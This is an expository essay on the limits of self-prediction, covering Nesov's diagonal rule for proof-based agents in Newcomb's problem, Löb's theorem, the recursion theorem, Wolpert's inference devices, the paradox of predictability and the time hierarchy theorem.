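Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, considers such an agent in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. There are two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the second box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. Here the predictor is always right. Let A = 1 mean taking only the second box, and A = 2 mean taking both. The agent should then find proofs of two statements:

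- If A = 1, then U = 1,000,000.
- If A = 2, then U = 1,000.

The agent would compare the payoffs and take one box. But suppose it first found a proof of "if A = 1, then U = 0". It would take both boxes, so A = 1 would be false. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so the agent would have made the bad prediction true by acting on it.

Löb's theorem shows that such a proof can exist. It states that for any formal system S that includes arithmetic, if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. *On decision-prediction fixed points* applies this to agents whose beliefs about themselves can be self-fulfilling, and compares it loosely to self-confidence. People who believe they can improve may work at it and succeed, while people who doubt it may not try.

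Let P be the bad prediction in Newcomb's problem, "if A = 1, then U = 0, and if A = 2, then U = 1,000". To keep the argument exact, we give the agent a device that determines whether S proves any given sentence. We also suppose that the agent checks P first and takes both boxes if S proves P.

1. Suppose that S proves P. The agent then takes both boxes, so A = 2.
2. The first half of P is then true because A = 1 is false, and the second half is true because taking both boxes pays $1,000. So P is true.
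3. S can describe the agent's program and carry out steps 1 and 2 itself. It therefore proves "if S proves P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves P. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Everything S has proved is true, but the statement the agent acted on gives no useful information about what would have happened if it had taken one box. An agent that asked about the two useful statements first would do better, so the order in which it considers proofs matters. Nesov wants a guarantee that does not depend on a lucky order.

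### The diagonal rule

He solves this with a rule that the agent applies first. For each action a, the agent checks whether S proves that it will not take a. If so, it immediately takes a.

The agent never has to use the rule if S is sound, meaning that S proves only truths. If S proved that the agent would not take one box, the agent would take one box, and S would have proved a falsehood. So S cannot prove that the agent will avoid either action. The agent thus uses the diagonal argument to guarantee that its own proof system cannot predict what it will do.

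The bad proof is now impossible as well. S still proves "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". If it also proved the bad prediction, "if A = 1, then U = 0", it could prove that A is not 1, since U cannot have both values, but S cannot prove that. Step 1 of the previous argument also fails, because a proof of P would now cause the agent to take one box.

Nesov also gives a finite version for ordinary programs, which have no device for checking whether a proof exists. Suppose that the proofs of the two useful statements have length at most L, and that the agent examines proofs in order of length. If the bad prediction had a proof no longer than L, we could combine it with a useful one to get a proof of "A is not 1" only slightly longer than 2L. The agent therefore first searches for proofs up to that length, and does the opposite of any prediction it finds about its action. If S is sound, it finds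 none. The bad prediction then has no proof of length L or less, so the agent finds the useful proofs first, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

A commenter called endoself pointed out that the length of this first search is part of the agent's program, so increasing it might also lengthen the proofs about the program. L could then rise along with the search that is supposed to cover it. Nesov accepted that this could happen, and replied that the method requires an L that remains an upper limit after the longer search is added.

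The agent can still make conditional predictions about itself, and it uses them to choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents may be able to cooperate if each can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". They don't need to prove "I will cooperate", and the diagonal rule prevents them from proving it too early. The result resembles Levi's thesis, except that the designer has to bring it about and it lasts only until the agent decides.

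Nesov also considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and learn what it predicted. The agent then takes both boxes, because their contents are already settled. The predictor therefore has to predict this, and the agent gets only $1,000. Nesov suggests extending the diagonal rule to the predictor, so that if the agent proves early on that the predictor predicted it would take one box, it takes both. This is meant to keep the agent from learning the prediction too soon, and might make its behaviour simple enough for the weaker predictor to work out. Nesov lists proving that this works as an open problem. The decision theorist Wei Dai asked how an agent could tell which parts of the world to make unpredictable in this way, and Nesov tentatively suggested any fact the agent can still predict when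 it assumes a particular choice.

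## Limits that no set of truth values removes

A program can have complete knowledge of its own text. For example, this Python program prints the number of characters it contains, counting the line break as one:

```
s = 's = {!r}\nprint(len(s.format(s)))'
print(len(s.format(s)))
```

The program correctly prints its own length, 63 characters. The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap at `{!r}`. The second line fills the gap with the template in quotation marks. This reproduces the program's full text, and the program then counts the characters. Quine's sentence about its own quotation works the same way.

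Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that we can do this for any task that uses a program's own text:

For every program p with two inputs, there is a program e such that running e on any input y gives the same result as running p on e's text and y.

In the example, p counts the characters in its first input and ignores the second. The proof resembles that of the diagonal lemma.

1. For any two-input program x, let D(x) be the program that takes one input y and runs x on x's own text and y. A program can write out D(x) mechanically from the text of x.
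2. Let q be the program that takes x and y, writes out D(x), and then runs p on D(x) and y.
3. Let e be D(q). By step 1, running e on y means running q on q's own text and y.
4. By step 2, this means running p on D(q) and y. But D(q) is e.

We can also choose a p that runs the program given as its first input and reverses the answer. The theorem then gives a program e that answers yes exactly when e answers no. When e runs, it runs a copy of itself, which runs another copy, and so on, so e never answers and there is no contradiction.

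Self-reference alone therefore does not prevent self-knowledge. The difficulty is in inferring a program's behaviour from its text. By Rice's theorem, if the results of some programs have a certain property and the results of others do not, no program can always determine which programs' results have it.

### Inference devices

The halting argument applies only to forecasters that are programs. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, drops this restriction and makes no assumptions about the laws of physics. His theory covers devices that predict, observe or remember.

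Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Let Γ be any quantity with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if:

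For every possible value γ of Γ, there is a setup x such that, in every history where X = x, the answer Y is yes exactly when Γ = γ.

A small example, adapted from Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has only three possible histories.

| History | Setup | Sky at noon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | cloudy | yes |
| b | 2 | cloudy | no |
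| c | 1 | clear | no |

Setup 1 gives the correct answer to "Will the sky be cloudy?" in both histories where it occurs. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where no is the correct answer to "Will the sky be clear?" The device therefore infers the state of the sky. The definition is generous, as Wolpert acknowledges, because it counts even answers that are right by accident, and this makes his impossibility results stronger.

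His first theorem is that every device has a quantity it cannot infer. The proof takes this quantity, Γ, to be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup for the liar question, "Is your answer no?" In every history with that setup, Y would have to be yes exactly when Y is no, which is impossible.

The device can be unable to correctly answer even a question that mentions only the physical state of the universe. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, known as Laplace's demon, that knows every force and position in the universe and can calculate the whole future. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the demon is answering yes at 11 a.m. Before 11, we ask the demon, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" Either answer will be wrong. If the demon answers yes, the universe will be in H. If it answers no, the universe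 will be outside H, because in classical mechanics two different states never lead to the same later state.

More computing power would not help the demon. Neither would a team of demons with an overseer who chooses among them, because the whole team is also a device. But Wolpert proves that for every quantity, some device can infer it. He notes that the limits often do not matter in practice because we rarely need a device that can infer everything.

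### Two devices that predict each other

A second device may be able to infer the first one's answers. By Wolpert's second theorem, the two cannot infer each other if their setups are independent, meaning every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob are two such devices. In the table below, Alice's setup determines the row and Bob's determines the column. Each cell shows whether their answers match.

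| | Bob's setup 1 | Bob's setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's setup 1 | same | same |
| Alice's setup 2 | different | different |

Alice can infer Bob's answer because she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer yes?" with setup 1 and "Is Bob's answer no?" with setup 2. To infer Alice's answer, Bob would need one column containing only "same" and another containing only "different". But each of his columns crosses both of Alice's rows, so it contains one of each. A larger table would not help, because a row of "same" and a column of "different" always share a cell.

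This argument fails if the setups are not independent. Wolpert shows that if two devices share a single setup and one can infer the other, then the second can also infer the first. Three devices with pairwise independent setups can also infer one another in a ring if any two of the setups together determine the third. Among devices whose setups are all independent, at most one can infer all the others.

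Wolpert also proves a version with probabilities, which he compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between two setups by tossing a fair coin. In the table above, Alice is always right about Bob, but Bob is right about Alice only half the time. They could instead always agree in the top left cell, always disagree in the bottom right cell, and agree half the time in the other two. Each would then be right 75% of the time, and neither could be right more often without the other being right less often.

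### Letting a device decline

Wolpert's devices answer only yes or no, so we can ask whether a third response would avoid his theorems.

The first theorem still holds, for the same reasons as with the liar and declining questions. A device that declines to answer avoids an error but fails to infer its own response, no matter how many responses are available.

The second theorem also holds when devices can decline to answer. Suppose that Alice has the setup for "Is Bob's answer yes?" and Bob has the setup for "Is Alice's answer no?" If both answer yes or no, at least one of them is wrong. They can avoid the error if one of them declines, but that device then has not inferred the other's answer.

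Reflective oracles do not remove this limit, because they describe only the probabilities of a program's outputs, while Wolpert's question is about what happens in a particular history.

### Forecasts shown to a device that defies them

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a counterpredictive device, which makes any forecast it receives false. At 11:59, a superintelligent forecaster presses a red or a blue button to predict which of two bulbs, one red and one blue, will light at noon. A simple circuit then lights the other bulb.

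This case is known as the paradox of predictability. If the universe is deterministic, its earlier state and the laws of physics determine which bulb will light. A forecaster that knew both should be able to calculate the colour, yet whichever button it presses is wrong.

According to Takács, Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a forecaster cannot predict a system that has obtained information about the forecaster. The system's behaviour then depends on the forecaster's, so the forecaster would have to predict itself. Popper based this argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic. His conclusion does not seem to follow, because the circuit obeys deterministic laws, and an observer who sees which button the forecaster presses can predict whether the bulb will light.

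The neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied the argument to people. He supposed that the brain works like clockwork and that a computer can predict a person's decision without disturbing their brain. If the person then learns of the prediction, their brain changes, and the computer's calculation no longer describes it. Unlike the circuit, the person does not have to act contrary to the prediction for this to happen.

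In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven considered a forecaster that keeps its forecast secret. Secrecy does not help if the person it is trying to predict has the same information and can repeat its calculation, because that person can then work out the forecast and do the opposite.

David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides could have enough time to finish their calculations. Suppose the forecaster predicts the person by simulating them, and the person defies the forecast by simulating the forecaster. Each then needs to run for more steps than the other, so they cannot both finish. Scriven's argument therefore shows that a fast enough person can defy a particular forecaster, but not that anyone can defy every forecaster. The reply does not apply to the two bulbs, because the circuit receives the forecast without having to calculate it.

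### Why determinism does not guarantee a forecast

Determinism means that the complete state of the universe at one time, together with the laws, determines its later states. Ismael resolves the paradox by pointing out that this doesn't imply that anyone inside the universe could ever know that complete state.

In Newtonian physics, a list of past events, however long, does not determine what happens next. Something not on the list might exert a force, so we would also have to know that the list was complete, which local observation cannot establish.

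Under relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some of the information relevant to any forecast about a later time may still be on its way when the forecast is made. Light covers about 18 million kilometres in a minute. An event 9 million kilometres away at 11:59 can therefore affect the bulbs at 11:59:30, but a forecaster beside them at 11:59 cannot yet know about it.

Ismael compares a forecaster that had all this information to a time traveller who tries to kill his own grandfather. Some accident, such as a jammed gun or a faulty circuit, would have to prevent a contradiction every time. Ordinary deterministic laws do not require such coincidences, so she concludes that determinism does not allow the complete information to reach the forecaster in time.

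Missing information cannot fully explain the failure, because the forecaster would still fail if we shielded the bulbs so well that distant events hardly mattered. Even then, according to Ismael's second point, the forecast is one of the causes of the result, so the forecaster has to predict its own forecast before it can predict the bulb. An outsider who sends no signal to the circuit does not have this problem.

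### Is self-prediction always impossible?

Takács makes the stronger claim that no physical agent can predict itself, even with complete information and unlimited computing power. She adapts MacKay's example to a man called Peter, whose computer displays a forecast of his decision.

1. The laws of nature and the state of Peter's brain imply that he will make decision P.
2. Peter reads this forecast, which changes the state of his brain.
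3. The laws and the new state may imply a different decision.

Step 3 shows only that reading a forecast may change what Peter does. Takács goes further and concludes that Peter can never predict his decision, since he can always contradict the forecast. However, if Peter would order coffee whatever the screen displayed, his reaction function is constant, and a forecast of coffee is still correct after he reads it. If he always follows the screen's suggestion, either "coffee" or "tea" would be a correct forecast. Every forecast is wrong only if he actually defies each one he reads.

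Step 1 also leaves out the screen. If the screen will affect Peter, a complete calculation has to include it, and the computer then has to solve an answer equation, which may have a solution. Wolpert criticises earlier arguments for a similar mistake, the claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot take account of their learning it. He rejects this claim because engineers already handle such effects in adaptive control theory, which covers machines that adjust to the results of their own actions.

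Takács's second argument is based on work by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers had argued that the paradox arises only if the forecaster is inside the universe, the system it predicts learns the forecast, and that system then defies it. According to Takács, Gijsbers replied that the first two conditions are unnecessary. Even a forecaster outside the universe will fail if a system inside can run the same algorithm and do the opposite of what it predicts.

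Gijsbers's reply seems right for two forecasters that use the same algorithm, but it doesn't cover an outside forecaster whose algorithm nothing inside the universe can run, or can run in time. Takács also overstates the halting theorem, which shows that no program can predict all programs, not that no deterministic system can be predicted. Many individual programs are easy to predict, including the one that prints 63.

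Ismael gives an example of successful self-prediction. If we ask a forecaster what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. She compares this to asking ourselves what we will decide, since deciding makes the answer true. This gives the truth-teller question a practical use, because the agent can choose the answer it prefers without risk of error.

### Why self-simulation comes too late

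An agent that doesn't defy forecasts of its own behavior may still be unable to finish one in time. Suppose a computer simulates itself from the moment it starts, and each simulated step takes 10 real steps. After 1,000 steps, the simulation has reached step 100. The simulated computer is running its own simulation, which has reached step 10, and that simulation contains another at step 1. These simulations may all be accurate, but they describe only the computer's past. Even if each simulated step took just one real step, the simulation would never get ahead of the computer.

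Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, extends self-simulation to entire universes. He assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute everything that happens in the universe, and that the universe could contain any Turing machine. He uses the recursion theorem to prove that such a universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. He does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

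Although the computer is only part of the universe, it can represent the whole. It does not need to store every future state at once, because it can start from a description and calculate the states in turn. Simulating its own evolution over a given period takes a universe longer than the period itself, and Wolpert also studies how much longer. His universe can therefore represent itself completely without being able to forecast its own future.

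We can predict what some programs will do without simulating them step by step. For example, if a program counts to a million and then prints "done", we can skip the counting and still know its output. We need a diagonal argument to show that some programs allow no such shortcut.

Let F be a forecaster that must answer within a million steps. Let D be a program that runs F for a million steps on the question "Will D output 1?" D outputs 0 if F answers yes, and 1 if F answers no or has not answered. The recursion theorem lets D include its own text in the question. F therefore either gives a wrong answer about D or runs out of time. But D always halts, so a forecaster with a larger budget can run D and see what it outputs.

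The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, extends this argument to all forecasting programs with the same budget. Let t(n) be an easily calculated function that gives the number of steps allowed for a question of length n. A diagonal program takes the text of any forecaster, runs the forecaster on that text for t(n) steps, and reverses its answer. Every forecaster that keeps to the budget therefore wrongly predicts what the diagonal program will do when given that forecaster's text. The diagonal program always halts, but it needs somewhat more than t(n) steps. A forecaster with a larger budget can predict this program, but the same construction then produces another program, which needs slightly more than the new budget, that the forecaster gets wrong.

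The physicist Seth Lloyd used computational limits of this kind to explain why people feel free. He argued that, in general, we cannot find out what we will decide without a calculation at least as complex as making the decision. Ismael objects that speed doesn't matter, because even if we could simulate a decision in advance, we could use the result to decide differently. This is true of someone who wants to defy the simulation, but Lloyd's limit also affects people who would do whatever it predicted.

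### Measuring a system from inside

A forecaster may also lack complete information about the present. Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it.

Suppose a computer has eight bits of memory and uses four of them to record the state of the whole memory. The memory has 256 possible states, but the record has only 16, so some different states must produce the same record.

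Counting is not enough if the observer has infinitely many possible states. Breuer's argument also covers this case.

1. The observer is only part of the system, so there are two states of the whole system that are the same for the observer and differ elsewhere.
2. The observer's record is part of the observer, so it is also the same in both states.
3. The observer therefore cannot tell from its record which of the two states the system is in.

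An observer can still recognise some states exactly. If the record 1111 occurs only when the computer's other four bits are all 0, that record identifies the whole memory. The argument depends on step 1. If the laws of nature made the observer's state determine the state of the rest of the system, no two such states would exist.

The recursion theorem doesn't conflict with this result. The Python program at the start of this section can reproduce its own text, but its state while running also includes the copy it has made, the point that execution has reached, and much else.

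### What would remove each limit

Some of these limits depend on revealing the forecast, others on the computation required, and others on the forecaster being part of the system it predicts, so they call for different remedies.

| Limit | Depends on | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit does the opposite of the forecast | revealing the forecast | hiding the forecast until a bulb has lit |
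| MacKay's person changes after hearing the forecast | revealing the forecast | hiding it, or finding one that is still correct once the person hears it |
| Scriven's person works out the forecast and defies it | computation | a forecaster that the person cannot simulate in time |
| A program needs more time than the forecaster has | computation | a larger budget, until the next such program |
| No program can solve the halting problem | computation | a halting oracle, but only for programs that do not call it |
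| Relevant information has not yet arrived | being part of the system | a view of the whole universe from outside |
| A device cannot infer its own answer | being part of the system | a different device |
| An observer cannot distinguish every state of its own system | being part of the system | an outside observer |

A new truth value would not help with any of these limits. It would change what the forecaster could say about the bulbs, but one of them would still light at noon. It could make the limit in the last row worse, because recording the new value would give the observer's own system more states to distinguish.
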